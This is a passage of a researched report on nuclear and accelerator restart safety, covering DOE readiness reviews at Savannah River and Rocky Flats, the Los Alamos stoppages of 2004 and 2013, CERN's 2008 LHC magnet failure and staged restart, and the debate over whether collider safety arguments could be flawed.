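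The Board's staff then watched several reviews during 1992 and found little consistency. Some plants were close to ready when their review began and others were not, for no apparent reason. Teams did not always follow their own procedures, and some lacked technical skill or independence from the managers under review. Managers often used the review to generate checklists that made up for their own weaknesses. These observations led to Recommendation 92-6.

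The end of the Cold War also raised the question of how much to improve a plant that would run only for a short campaign. DOE had told the Board that it did not intend to spend as much time and money on improving such plants. In Recommendation 92-5, dated 17 August 1992, the Board pointed out that mistakes, equipment failures and safety violations are more likely than usual when a plant restarts after a long idle period or takes on new work. A short clean-up campaign in an old building may involve both.

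The Board asked Watkins to decide which plants would keep operating, which would close and which would go on standby. It recommended that plants with a long future reach the standard DOE was aiming for at K-Reactor and Building 559, and that any plant restarting after long idleness have ORRs by both the contractor and DOE. If national security required a restart before all the upgrades were complete, the Board wanted independent reviewers to confirm that the compensatory measures were good enough. DOE accepted the recommendation in December.

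### Did the reviews prevent unsafe restarts?

Building 559 is some evidence that they did. DOE had a completed review, the Board rejected it, and the second round led to further corrections. However, neither DOE's annual report nor the Board's lists those corrections, so it is hard to say how dangerous a restart in 1991 would have been.

The contractor and DOE both reviewed HB-Line and let it start, and workers were contaminated within a week. This is evidence against the effectiveness of readiness reviews. These reviews may even have made matters worse by giving managers unearned confidence. The Board's intervention delayed the next restart until the plant had undergone a proper review, so HB-Line is a better argument for outside scrutiny of reviews than for reviews alone.

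At K-Reactor, tests, repairs and engineering analysis revealed many of the serious faults before the ORRs took place. The power limit is a striking example. Westinghouse originally scheduled the reactor to restart in September 1990 at about half power. In early October, DOE reported the possible melting of the rods. A readiness review that September would probably have missed the problem, because reviewers do not redo the safety analysis.

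The approval requirement may still have mattered, because it gave the engineers time. Managers could not start the reactor until DOE's reviewers and the Secretary were satisfied, and in the meantime the Board kept asking questions, particularly about earthquakes. Some of those questions led DOE to do reinforcement and analysis before the restart that it had planned for later. The Board was careful about claiming credit, writing that it was seldom possible to say which organisation had contributed most to an improvement.

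### Did they waste money on plants nobody needed?

In March 1993, O'Leary announced that K-Reactor would go into cold standby, which made it unlikely ever to run again. It had operated for 52 days. According to Lippman's *Washington Post* report, *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut; 1,200 Layoffs Set* (1993), DOE had spent about $1.5 billion on repairing and modernising the reactor since 1988, and another $75 million on a cooling tower that it would never use. At least 1,200 workers would lose their jobs. An earlier DOE estimate, which GAO reported in 1991, included the cost of operating the reactors and came to $3.2 billion for fiscal years 1989 to 1993, plus $1.05 billion for safety work not required for restart.

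The reactor lost its purpose because the arsenal was shrinking. Tritium decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so warheads need fresh supplies. But DOE could recover enough from dismantled weapons to last until about 2010. Planned cuts also let DOE delay work on a new tritium source until at least 1997, according to GAO.

John Tuck, who had overseen the weapons complex under Watkins, told Lippman that it would be unfair to call the money wasted, because DOE had made its decisions before the Soviet Union collapsed. This is a fair defence of the choices made in 1989 and 1990, but a weaker one for later choices. In February 1991, sixteen months before the restart, GAO reported that tritium needs had fallen dramatically and that existing supplies would last several years without any reactor. DOE gave up on P-Reactor that month, but in January 1993 it was still preparing K-Reactor for another start.

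Little of this $1.5 billion can have gone on the reviews. A pair of full reviews takes roughly 1,200 working days, which would cost a tiny fraction of that sum. Most of the money went on making an old reactor fit to pass. The reviewers' job was to judge whether K-Reactor was ready. The Secretary and Congress were responsible for deciding whether the country still needed it, and they should have done so before the repairs.

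The charge of waste is weaker for the other plants. HB-Line still had NASA as a customer. Rocky Flats had lost its production work but still had plutonium residues that needed to be made safe. DOE decided the purpose of Building 707 before the review and limited the review to that purpose.

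## The Los Alamos stoppages of 2004 and 2013

The restarts at Savannah River and Rocky Flats each involved one reactor, plant or building. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico stopped work at nearly the whole laboratory, where most activities involved no nuclear material. The laboratory's main task is to keep US warheads reliable without test explosions. At the time, the University of California ran it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. In 2013 another director stopped work in only one building, the plutonium facility, but restarting it took much longer.

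### Why the laboratory stopped in 2004

On 7 July 2004, staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. In both cases, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up the incident. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had also risen, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work except what managers designated as critical.

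The missing disks turned out never to have existed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that two employees had signed an inventory sheet without taking the inventory, and that thousands of staff left their normal work to search for the disks. DOE also told its other sites to stop using such media until they had counted their own, which cost them a reported $13.2 million. But the laser injury did happen, as did earlier incidents such as the plutonium contamination of two workers in August 2003.

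### Sorting 384 activities by risk

The day after the halt, managers from the laboratory and NNSA's local site office began assigning a risk level to each of the laboratory's 384 activities. The level determined what staff had to show before they could resume the activity.

| Risk level | Activities | What staff had to show | Who approved | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341, such as administration and unclassified computing | Each employee had met a supervisor one-to-one, was committed to the rules and had finished set reading and training | A laboratory associate director | 75% by 31 July, all by 18 August 2004 |
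| 2 (moderate) | 25, such as light laboratory work | A self-assessment, with urgent problems corrected; a board of senior laboratory and NNSA managers then checked it | The director and the manager of NNSA's site office | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December 2004 |
| 3 (high) | 18, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | The same, plus an independent review of the facility | The same two; work with classified disks also needed the Deputy Secretary of Energy | 21% by 25 October, 47% by 16 December 2004, 78% by 3 February 2005 |

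The self-assessments found 430 problems that staff had to correct before resuming work and 3,047, about seven in eight of the total, that could wait until afterward. This division was much like the one between pre-start and post-start findings. The nuclear facilities also came under DOE's readiness order, and in September 2004 the Board planned to send extra staff to watch their readiness assessments. For the rest of the laboratory, managers had to design a restart process while work was stopped.

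Managers could let any activity continue under special NNSA oversight, whatever its risk, if they considered it mission-critical or necessary for the laboratory's own safety. This exemption, called risk level 0, covered some explosive tests for warhead work. It also covered a shipment of test fuel to France, which officials said would otherwise have faced several years' delay and $1 billion in extra costs. The exempt activities still had to pass the review for their level of hazard, and some of the explosive tests did not get full approval until May 2005, when the stand-down officially ended. Some of the most dangerous work therefore went ahead for ten months under NNSA oversight before its review was complete, while desk workers had waited up to a month for permission to resume.

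### What the halt cost

The laboratory estimated the cost of the 2004 stoppage at $121 million and NNSA put it at up to $370 million, but neither had measured it. NNSA's site office manager told the laboratory on 30 July to track the costs, but the laboratory didn't set up accounting codes for the stoppage until January 2005, when most work had resumed. The laboratory's chief financial officer said that doing so earlier would have slowed the restart, because it would have meant creating more than 4,000 codes and training staff to use them.

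The laboratory based its estimate on each unit's average daily labour cost. Managers estimated what percentage of their staff's time normally went to work at each risk level, and the laboratory counted only the share for levels that were still suspended. NNSA's finance officials could not check those percentages, so they counted a unit's entire labour cost until its last activity resumed.

GAO illustrates the difference between the laboratory's and NNSA's methods with a hypothetical unit whose labour costs $10,000 a day and whose staff spend 40 percent of their time on level 1 work, 50 percent on level 2 and 10 percent on level 3. Once levels 1 and 2 had resumed, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day, while NNSA would still count $10,000.

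This difference accounts for about half the gap between the estimates. The laboratory counted $74 million in labour for its research programmes, and NNSA counted $196 million. Most of the rest is overhead, such as management and administration. The laboratory counted $23 million for support staff, covering only the time when their own work was stopped. NNSA counted $154 million, reasoning that support staff who had returned to work were still supporting programmes that were still stopped.

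GAO concluded that nobody could now calculate the true cost, but the laboratory's figure is probably too low. Including overheads would have raised it to about $155 million by the laboratory's own method. The estimate also left out the time of the 15 review board members, who spent at least four months on the restart. Some scientists who were shut out of their experiments wrote papers or cleared a backlog of low-risk work, and the laboratory may have counted this as normal activity. NNSA officials said their own figure was too high. The true cost is therefore more likely to lie between $155 million and $370 million than at either end. Neither estimate specifically covers correcting the 3,047 remaining problems or making up for programme delays.

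The order in which managers acted also affected the cost. NNSA questioned $14.3 million of the bill, including $8 million in staff costs for the first two days, or about $4 million a day with nearly everyone stopped. It took eleven working days for three-quarters of the low-risk activities to resume. At that daily rate, stopping everyone for eleven days would have cost $44 million, a large part of the $97 million in labour costs that the laboratory estimated for the whole stand-down. The calculation is rough because some activities resumed sooner, but it suggests that much of the money went on stopping work that managers classed as low-risk the next day, and that sorting the activities first would have saved a good deal of it.

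The halt affected nuclear weapons programmes more than others, because many of their activities were hazardous and stayed suspended for longer. The final design review for refurbishing the W76, a Navy warhead, was three months late, and a major X-ray facility for weapons tests was delayed by six months. Another laboratory, Sandia, could not build 300 warhead components because Los Alamos could not supply the parts. Managers kept almost all the main delivery dates by dropping some tests and leaving less time to analyse the others, so an unexpected result would have been harder to deal with. Outside the weapons programmes, the laboratory cancelled a training session for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field without it.

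### What the halt achieved

NNSA's site office manager supported the halt, called its duration reasonable and thought it "likely noteworthy for its efficiency". Before July, he and the laboratory had discussed smaller stoppages at individual facilities but had not reached agreement. Two senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee supported the halt but objected to taxpayers paying for it.

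The stoppage brought some concrete gains. Staff corrected the 430 urgent problems. The laboratory cut its classified disks and drives from about 35,000 to 20,000 and moved those that remained into 20 central libraries with daily inventories. The head of the simulation programme said his staff had used the time to complete a software quality review.

GAO was less sure that people's behaviour had changed. It reported that after the halt began, staff failed to follow procedures in at least three serious incidents. In March 2005, several employees breathed contaminated air after taking off their protective equipment. In June, two people inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them took seven weeks to tell managers, despite having been in hospital. The incidents resembled those that had led to the halt, but three are too few to show whether the overall rate fell.

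Laboratory officials told GAO that employees knew the rules but had long regarded the precautions as too cumbersome and not really necessary. This attitude had little to do with how hazardous a task was, so grading the restart by hazard was a poor way to detect it. For nine in ten activities, the only check on attitudes was a conversation with a supervisor. As a financial remedy, GAO wanted DOE to extend a laboratory contract only if the contractor earned an overall rating of "outstanding", a higher standard than the proposed new Los Alamos contract set.

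### The plutonium facility before the 2013 pause

When the 2004 halt began, the plutonium facility had not finished corrective work from the August 2003 contamination. In its September letter, the Board noted that some of the laboratory's safety bases needed updating, particularly the plutonium facility's. Three years later, a related weakness stopped work at the facility.

How much plutonium can safely sit in one place depends on its shape, its surroundings, and whether water is present, because water slows neutrons and makes a chain reaction easier to start. To prevent accidents, specialists in criticality safety set a limit for each operation and write an evaluation explaining it. The Department of Energy's *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016) found that most of the evaluations did not record the assumptions behind the limits. The laboratory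 suspended work with fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) in 2007 because of doubts about the evaluations. Work resumed in 2008, after experts set conservative interim limits to apply while staff rewrote hundreds of evaluations.

The rewriting slowed when specialists began to leave in 2011. By June 2013 only two analysts remained, and the laboratory estimated that it needed about 25. Reviewers cited by DOE blamed the departures on distrust between the specialists and their managers, after a reorganisation that moved the group lower in the hierarchy and that its members saw as punishment. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) focuses instead on an incident in August 2011, when technicians placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, risking a chain reaction. The two accounts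 are compatible, since specialists who already felt ignored might well have taken the incident as confirmation that they were.

In the first half of 2013, operators broke criticality rules about twice as often as in the previous two years. The Los Alamos Study Group's *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4* gives the Board's count of 15 infractions in those six months, compared with 16 in all of 2011 and 15 in all of 2012.

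On 27 June 2013 the director, Charles McMillan, paused the facility's programme work. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013*, written for the Board (Davis and Verhaagen 2013), records that he acted on the results of procedure and criticality safety reviews and on other recent assessments. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing*, Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, had telephoned him to recommend an immediate shutdown. Whether she advised or ordered it mattered for the restart, because the 2010 order required a full ORR when a DOE official shut a facility down for safety reasons. Officially the pause was the director's decision, and each operation went through either the laboratory's release process or a readiness assessment.

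### Resuming one operation at a time

The facility had about 300 operations that used fissile material, and the laboratory released them one by one. NNSA's status report of November 2013 describes the steps:

- Operators went through the criticality documents for the operation and checked that the description was accurate and that they could follow the controls.
- They walked through the procedure to see whether they could perform it as written.
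- Staff rewrote the procedure to include the criticality limits and the labels for containers.
- The criticality specialists reviewed the new version.
- The director or his deputy approved a file of evidence and released the operation.

NNSA had also promised the Board clearer limits posted at workstations and refresher training for everyone who handled fissile material.

The laboratory mainly graded operations by the amount and form of the plutonium. In November 2013 the director delegated authority to release some operations using up to 520 grams, but he kept the decision for operations using large volumes of plutonium solution. The laboratory also planned stricter controls for larger amounts, with independent checks on any process using more than three kilograms of plutonium metal.

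In 2004, the laboratory matched each activity's review to its existing hazard. After the 2013 stoppage, it also reduced the hazard by lowering the permitted amounts of plutonium. With less plutonium present, an error in an evaluation or by an operator was less likely to start a chain reaction, so DOE's reviewers thought it acceptable to resume simpler work before the evaluations were complete.

A shortage of specialists determined how quickly operations could resume. While validating their procedures, operators asked for changes to about 280 of the documents that set criticality limits, and these changes had to wait for the few people qualified to review them. The laboratory borrowed staff from two other laboratories, recruited new analysts and brought back retirees to train them. It also set criteria for which changes could wait until after an operation had resumed.

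### The formal reviews

By August 2014, the laboratory had resumed plutonium-238 work, waste handling, storage and several kinds of testing, all with compensatory measures. More than a year had passed since the pause, and NNSA told the Board in a September 2014 letter that all the remaining processes needed a readiness assessment under DOE's order. The laboratory would assess some of these itself, such as assembly and inspection. For others, including pyrochemistry, which purifies plutonium at high temperature, a federal team would do its own assessment after the laboratory's.

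A team reviewed machining in June 2015 and found that the laboratory had no approved procedure for opening plutonium components on a lathe. The operators demonstrated the lathe on a different container, and the reviewers read a draft procedure and watched a video. They made approval of the procedure a pre-start finding. In November a team reviewed work on pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Operators moved plutonium around the room on a cart, but the safety analysis did not explicitly cover the cart passing other plutonium. The team made this a post-start finding.

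The Department of Energy's independent oversight office observed both reviews and judged them thorough. Both teams recommended restarting. The office attributed the success of the federal reviews to earlier checks of each operation, first by managers and then by a separate laboratory team.

But each federal review covered only one group of operations, and none covered the whole criticality safety programme, so the machining team recommended a separate review of the programme. The criticality experts came from other sites, but many team members belonged to NNSA's Los Alamos field office, which was responsible for overseeing the laboratory. The independent oversight office found that the field office had gone several years without formally reviewing how the facility conducted its operations.

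Furnace and casting work came next. In February 2016 the laboratory's own team made three pre-start findings, including inconsistent use of the criticality requirements. A federal review followed, and the field office manager approved the restart in May.

Pyrochemistry came last. In August the laboratory's team concluded that the people, procedures and equipment would be ready once the pre-start findings were closed. But it also doubted that the systems for finding and tracking problems were good enough to keep operations safe, which the Board's staff recorded as a post-start finding. The team was probably right that any weakness in these systems would not make the first day's work unsafe. However, the laboratory had identified failure to find and correct problems as one of the root causes in 2013, and three years later its own reviewers still doubted that this had been fixed.

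The federal team finished in early September. Its one pre-start finding concerned a tube that operators place above molten plutonium. According to Verhaagen and Plaue (2016), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 9, 2016*, the criticality evaluation assumed that a mistake with the tube was unlikely, but the procedure was too loose to support that assumption. A readiness review can catch this kind of error without redoing the analysis, because reviewers can compare the assumption with the operators' instructions. The field office manager authorised the restart on 22 September 2016.

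That was nearly 39 months after the pause, but the laboratory had finished only a revised scope of the restart. The aqueous chloride process, which NNSA had listed for a federal assessment in 2014, still awaited a review in April 2017. This helps explain why Scientific American's *Nuclear Weapons Site Alarms Shut Off, Scientists Inhale Uranium* refers to a four-year shutdown. The Secretary of Energy had ordered the 2016 oversight review partly because of significant delays to the facility's programmes, but the reviewers did not quantify the cost.

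### Restarting before the repair was finished

In September 2015 the laboratory still judged its criticality evaluations and the requirements for fighting fires near fissile material deficient. About 250 corrective actions remained open, and the Department of Energy's reviewers expected full compliance to take years. They nevertheless supported the restarts because the resumed operations were simple and the lower limits left a wide margin. Fixing everything first would have kept the facility idle for much longer, and operators would have lost practice. The operators the reviewers interviewed accepted the stricter rules and said they should have worked that way from the beginning.

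This approach had already proved weak in the same building. The interim limits of 2008 were also meant to last only until the evaluations were rewritten, but the specialists left, the rewriting stalled and the facility operated under the limits for five years. Neither the laboratory nor NNSA had formally recorded the limits as a compensatory measure, which made it easier to forget that they were temporary. In 2015 the oversight office found a similar lapse in record-keeping, as the laboratory had no complete list of the measures its restarted work relied on.

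The restart also took time from the people who were supposed to keep the resumed work safe. Managers were meant to observe operations regularly, but one group leader said he had no time to do so during the restart. Of more than 360 observation reports from July to October 2015, about 11 percent did not describe what the manager had seen, and a few were about such things as pedestrian crossings. The laboratory had also suspended its independent checks of ongoing work so that the staff could help with the restart.

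Such checks might have caught a problem in one resumed operation. Staff stored waste drums side by side before measuring them, assuming from the waste's origin that none held more than 200 grams of fissile material. They therefore discovered a drum over that amount only after it had stood beside the others. This happened at least once, and the operators' procedure had no instructions for it. The oversight office suggested changing the process so that staff would find such drums earlier.

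The record after the restart was mixed. Several operations departed from their approved process, and managers had to significantly change the procedure for moving material. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in 2017 that the laboratory had 10 of the 27 fully qualified criticality engineers it needed, up from two in 2013. *Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab* (Montoya Bryan, 2017) describes an internal memo in which laboratory officials disputed the 2017 press investigation and reassured employees that the facility was safe.

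A shortage of specialists can do more damage after a restart than before it. While the facility was paused, a short-staffed group could delay a release until it had checked the work. Once hundreds of operations were running, the same people had to answer operators' questions, investigate infractions and rewrite old evaluations, and operations continued even when they fell behind. Federal oversight was also understaffed. In May 2022, according to the Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*, qualified staff filled only 21 percent of the posts for NNSA's resident overseers at Los Alamos.

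## CERN's collider and the staged start of accelerators

Physicists start a new particle accelerator in stages, much as Los Alamos restarted its plutonium facility. Most large accelerators are chains of machines, each speeding up a beam of particles and passing it to the next. Staff first test the magnets and safety systems with no beam. They then send a weak beam through the first machine and extend it along the chain as they confirm that each part works. Finally, they raise the beam's energy and intensity towards the design values.

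The early steps are fairly safe for people because operators can switch off the beam instantly, and most of the radiation stops with it. A fault at this stage should also do less damage, provided the designers have understood which faults are possible.

### Accelerator readiness reviews in the United States

DOE issued the first version of its separate safety order for accelerators in November 1992, a month after accepting Recommendation 92-6. According to *Safety of Department of Energy accelerators*, DOE wanted safety comparable to that of reactors without the rigidity of its nuclear orders. The order required one readiness review before commissioning, the phase of first beam tests, and another before routine operation.

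The current version is DOE's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), approved on 5 August 2026. Two documents correspond to the safety basis of a nuclear facility. The safety assessment document analyses the hazards, and the accelerator safety envelope sets the limits and controls operators must follow. The laboratory must also have a process for judging whether a change or discovery falls outside that analysis. An accelerator readiness review, which must be independent, then checks that the hardware, people and procedures match the two documents. The contractor must resolve the pre-start issues. Machines of 10 million electronvolts or less are exempt, as are simple ones whose hazards stay in the immediate work area.

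The 2026 order requires reviews before commissioning "and/or" routine operation, and one review before commissioning may cover both. Combining them saves a review but loses much of the benefit of a staged start, because reviewers who come before the first beam can't see how the crew handles it. The contractor itself must confirm that it has completed the commissioning work needed for safe operation.

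DOE's role at each step has also shrunk. *Procedure 5 Accelerator Readiness Reviews*, a laboratory procedure written under an earlier version of the order, requires managers to wait for DOE's approval before they begin commissioning or operations. Rules at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California require approval before each phase. Under the 2026 order, the contractor only has to "inform" DOE's field manager. DOE still approves the safety envelope, any activity that goes beyond it, and the restart after any shutdown DOE ordered over a violation of the envelope. Existing contracts keep the older requirements until DOE amends them, so the change may reach laboratories at different times.

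A plan from NSLS-II (2011), an X-ray source then under construction at Brookhaven National Laboratory, shows how a laboratory prepares for one of these phases. It covers only the booster, the ring that accelerates electrons before they enter the main ring. The plan sets out the controls that had to be in place and the procedures that staff had to write before commissioning. It contains no findings because it predates the review, which was to follow once managers had declared the booster ready.

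Laboratories also hold reviews of this kind on their own initiative. Jefferson Lab's *LCLSII Cryomodule TTO* explains why the Virginia laboratory wanted one before it tested accelerator sections for SLAC's X-ray laser in California. Staff from both laboratories would operate the equipment, some of them remotely, so the reviewers had to examine both the equipment and who was responsible for what.

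### What CERN had tested by September 2008

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around an underground ring and collide them. The design energy is 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam, which gives each proton more than 7,000 times the energy of its own mass. Superconducting magnets bend and focus the beams. Liquid helium keeps the magnets within two degrees of absolute zero, where their cables carry current without resistance. The current in the magnets must rise in proportion to the beam energy.

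The ring has eight sectors with separate magnet circuits, so CERN could test them one at a time, raising the current in stages. *LHC Status Report* (Evans, 2008) records that when the first beams went round on 10 September 2008, seven sectors had reached 9,300 amperes, enough for 5.5 TeV. Sector 3-4 had reached only 7,000 amperes, or about 4 TeV, which was ample for the first beams at 0.45 TeV. Staff went back to finish testing sector 3-4 a few days later, while the machine had no beam.

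### The failure of 19 September

That morning, staff were raising the current in sector 3-4 by 10 amperes a second. At 8,700 amperes, a joint in the cable between two magnets lost its superconductivity and began to heat. Instruments measured 300 millivolts, then 1 volt 0.39 seconds later. The power supply cut out, and after 0.86 seconds a switch opened to drain the circuit's energy into resistors. By the end of the first second, an electric arc had burned through the helium enclosure.

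Helium poured into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. The relief valves opened but could not release it fast enough, and the pressure pushed magnets off their supports and broke some of their anchors in the concrete floor. CERN (2008) reported that the safety systems had performed as expected and that nobody had been at risk. The systems that detect a fault and cut the current did perform as expected, but the relief valves were too small for the leak. CERN acknowledged in *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) that the designers had planned for a lower rate of helium release. A readiness reviewer who accepted that design would have found no fault with the valves.

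The arc destroyed the joint, so CERN could only infer what had been wrong with it. *LHC Status*, a later CERN presentation, includes a fault tree that lists missing solder, a resistance of 220 billionths of an ohm, and the lack of any sensitive detector on the cable. At 8,700 amperes, such a joint would produce about 2 millivolts before it overheated, far too little for the instruments to detect. The heat in a joint rises with the square of the current, so this one gave off about 11 watts in the earlier test at 7,000 amperes, which it passed without any sign of how close it was to failure, and 17 watts when it failed.

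The tests showed that a sector could survive a given current, but not that all its joints were sound. CERN developed more sensitive methods, applied them elsewhere in the ring, and found two joints inside magnets with resistances far outside the expected range. Both magnets had already performed at full current in individual tests. If CERN had finished testing sector 3-4 before the first beam, the same accident would probably have happened some weeks earlier, because the beam played no part in it. The test itself was hazardous, and CERN had not limited the damage that a failure could do.

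### Repair and new protection

In October 2008, CERN expected to repair at most 29 magnets, and Physics World reported that CERN had enough spare parts to restart in 2009 at the full 7 TeV. By December, CERN planned to remove 53 magnets from the tunnel, 39 of which needed new cores. Soot from the arc and fragments of insulation had also contaminated the beam pipes. The beams returned on 20 November 2009, fourteen months after the accident, at a much lower energy than 7 TeV.

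CERN designed a system to detect abnormal resistance in the joints, which required about 2,000 electronic crates and 160 kilometres of cable. According to CERN (2009), this system would have prevented the September accident. Other changes were meant to limit the damage if the system failed to prevent another accident. New relief valves would eventually increase the area through which helium could escape 40-fold, enough for a release twice as large as the one in September, and CERN strengthened the anchors of some magnets. CERN also set up a task force on the safety of people underground, which reported in *Task Force Report, Safety of Personnel in LHC underground areas* (Delille, Evrard and colleagues, 2009).

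The new tests exposed another weakness, in the copper that carries the current through each joint if the cable warms up and stops superconducting. In some joints the copper connection was poor, so a magnet that warmed up for an ordinary reason could lead to another burnt joint. CERN's *LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run* (2009) describes tests of the ring's 10,000 high-current connections, which ended in July 2009. CERN repaired many of the worst copper connections and left others that were good enough for a lower current.

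### Running at half energy

In February 2009, a workshop at Chamonix, France, recommended restarting the collider at 5 TeV, according to Cold Facts' *Recommendations made for LHC startup* (2009). After the copper tests, CERN chose to start at 3.5 TeV and raise the energy towards 5 TeV once the operators had gained experience. Halving the current cuts the heat in a bad joint to a quarter.

CERN approached even this energy in steps. Bordry (2010) reports that the magnets stayed below 2,000 amperes, enough for 1.18 TeV, while staff installed and tested the new protection system. The beam's stored energy also had to increase more than a thousandfold, from at most 30 kilojoules in 2009 to about 35 megajoules for the 2010 goal. Myers and Zimmermann (2010), in *Chamonix'10 Summary*, called for procedures to authorise increases in intensity and to control who could bypass a safety interlock.

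By that workshop, in January 2010, simulations showed that 3.5 TeV was safe and that 5 TeV was risky without repairs. The simulations used pessimistic inputs but no other safety margin. Participants compared running at 3.5 TeV and then repairing every joint for 7 TeV in a single long shutdown with stopping earlier for the minimum repairs needed for 5 TeV. The second plan relied on measuring the copper near the limit of the instruments' resolution, so staff might miss a bad joint. It might also need an equally long shutdown, and it would expose workers to more radiation. The participants unanimously preferred the first plan. According to CERN Courier's *CERN prepares for long 7 TeV run* (2010), CERN decided to run at 3.5 TeV for 18 to 24 months.

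The choice was fairly easy because the experiments also wanted the first plan, which promised enough data to overtake the rival American collider, the Tevatron. A year later CERN had to decide whether to go to 4 TeV. Its *Chamonix 2011 Proposals for Decisions* (2011) estimated that another burnt joint would stop the machine for 8 to 12 months and severely damage CERN's reputation. It put the benefit to the search for the Higgs boson, then the most wanted undiscovered particle, at about 30 percent and concluded that this "does not justify the risk". If lost data had been the only concern, the yearly chance of an accident would have had to be roughly 30 percent or more to cancel out that gain. CERN considered the chance low, so it evidently gave a lot of weight to avoiding a second public failure.

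The people responsible for the machine also judged its readiness. Steve Myers, CERN's director for accelerators, chaired the workshops, and the laboratory's directorate made the final decisions. *CERN MAC Introduction* (Myers, 2009) describes a new committee to advise the directorate on the machines, but the committee could not block a start. DOE's rules for nuclear facilities would have required reviewers from outside line management.

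The reduced energy still worked well as a condition of restart because CERN could calculate how the danger fell with the current and test this on samples, and because it had decided that repairing every joint would end the restriction. K-Reactor's 30 percent ceiling was similarly based on analysis. The interim plutonium limits at Los Alamos also had an end point, but the laboratory lost the specialists it needed to reach it.

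### Could the collisions destroy the Earth?

CERN also had to address a safety concern that magnet tests could not settle, because some physicists had speculated that high-energy collisions might create microscopic black holes or other objects that would consume the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, traces the public concern to 1999, when Brookhaven was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC).

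CERN commissioned a safety report from independent experts, published in 2003, and an update before the collider started. Four of the five authors of the update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), belonged to CERN's theory division, so they worked for the organisation that wanted to start the collider, although they didn't run it.

Ellis and colleagues base their main argument on cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike the Earth from space. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary proton needs an energy of 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts to match a collision between two 7 TeV beams. From the measured rate of such cosmic rays, they calculated that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> had struck the Earth since it formed. About 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in total would take place in each of the LHC's two main detectors. The Earth has therefore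 undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

The comparison has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a collision between two opposite beams can leave its products nearly at rest. Ellis and colleagues therefore gave several further arguments about black holes:

- Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC could not make black holes at all, and if extra dimensions of space made them possible, they should decay almost at once.
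- A black hole that somehow did not decay would probably carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both still exist.
- If black holes were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Black holes that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still see old ones.

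A black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics that would make it decay. If that physics is wrong, black holes might survive, but they would probably stay charged, and the second argument would then apply.

Ellis and colleagues separately considered strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into the same kind of matter. Experiments at RHIC had shown that collisions of heavy nuclei reach more than a trillion degrees, so hot that a strangelet would be very unlikely to form. The Moon has also survived billions of years of similar collisions on its surface.

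### The objection that the argument could be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, did not claim to have found an error in this reasoning. They pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only if its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

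Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that disaster follows. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. This correction hardly matters for everyday risks, but it dominates when the calculated risk is tiny.

To show that such flaws are common, they cited a study estimating that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the leading ones. They also cited the strangelet analysis behind RHIC's safety report, which put the risk below two in a billion per year through a chain of about 30 steps. After RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis had left out a selection effect. Observers can only live on a planet that has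 survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger, as their new estimate was below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be for the LHC. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from a risk to 6.5 billion people, the chance that the argument is flawed and a disaster happens must stay below about 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to study it before the LHC went ahead on the basis of the report.

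### Replies to the objection

Ord and colleagues answered several replies they expected. Uncertainty can usually push an estimate either way, but an estimate close to zero can hardly fall. Any argument can be wrong, but independent arguments are less likely to all be wrong, which is why they praised the layered case on black holes. Their objection doesn't rule out harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, since not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. Their own paper could also be wrong, but even if it had only a 10 percent chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise about a hundredfold.

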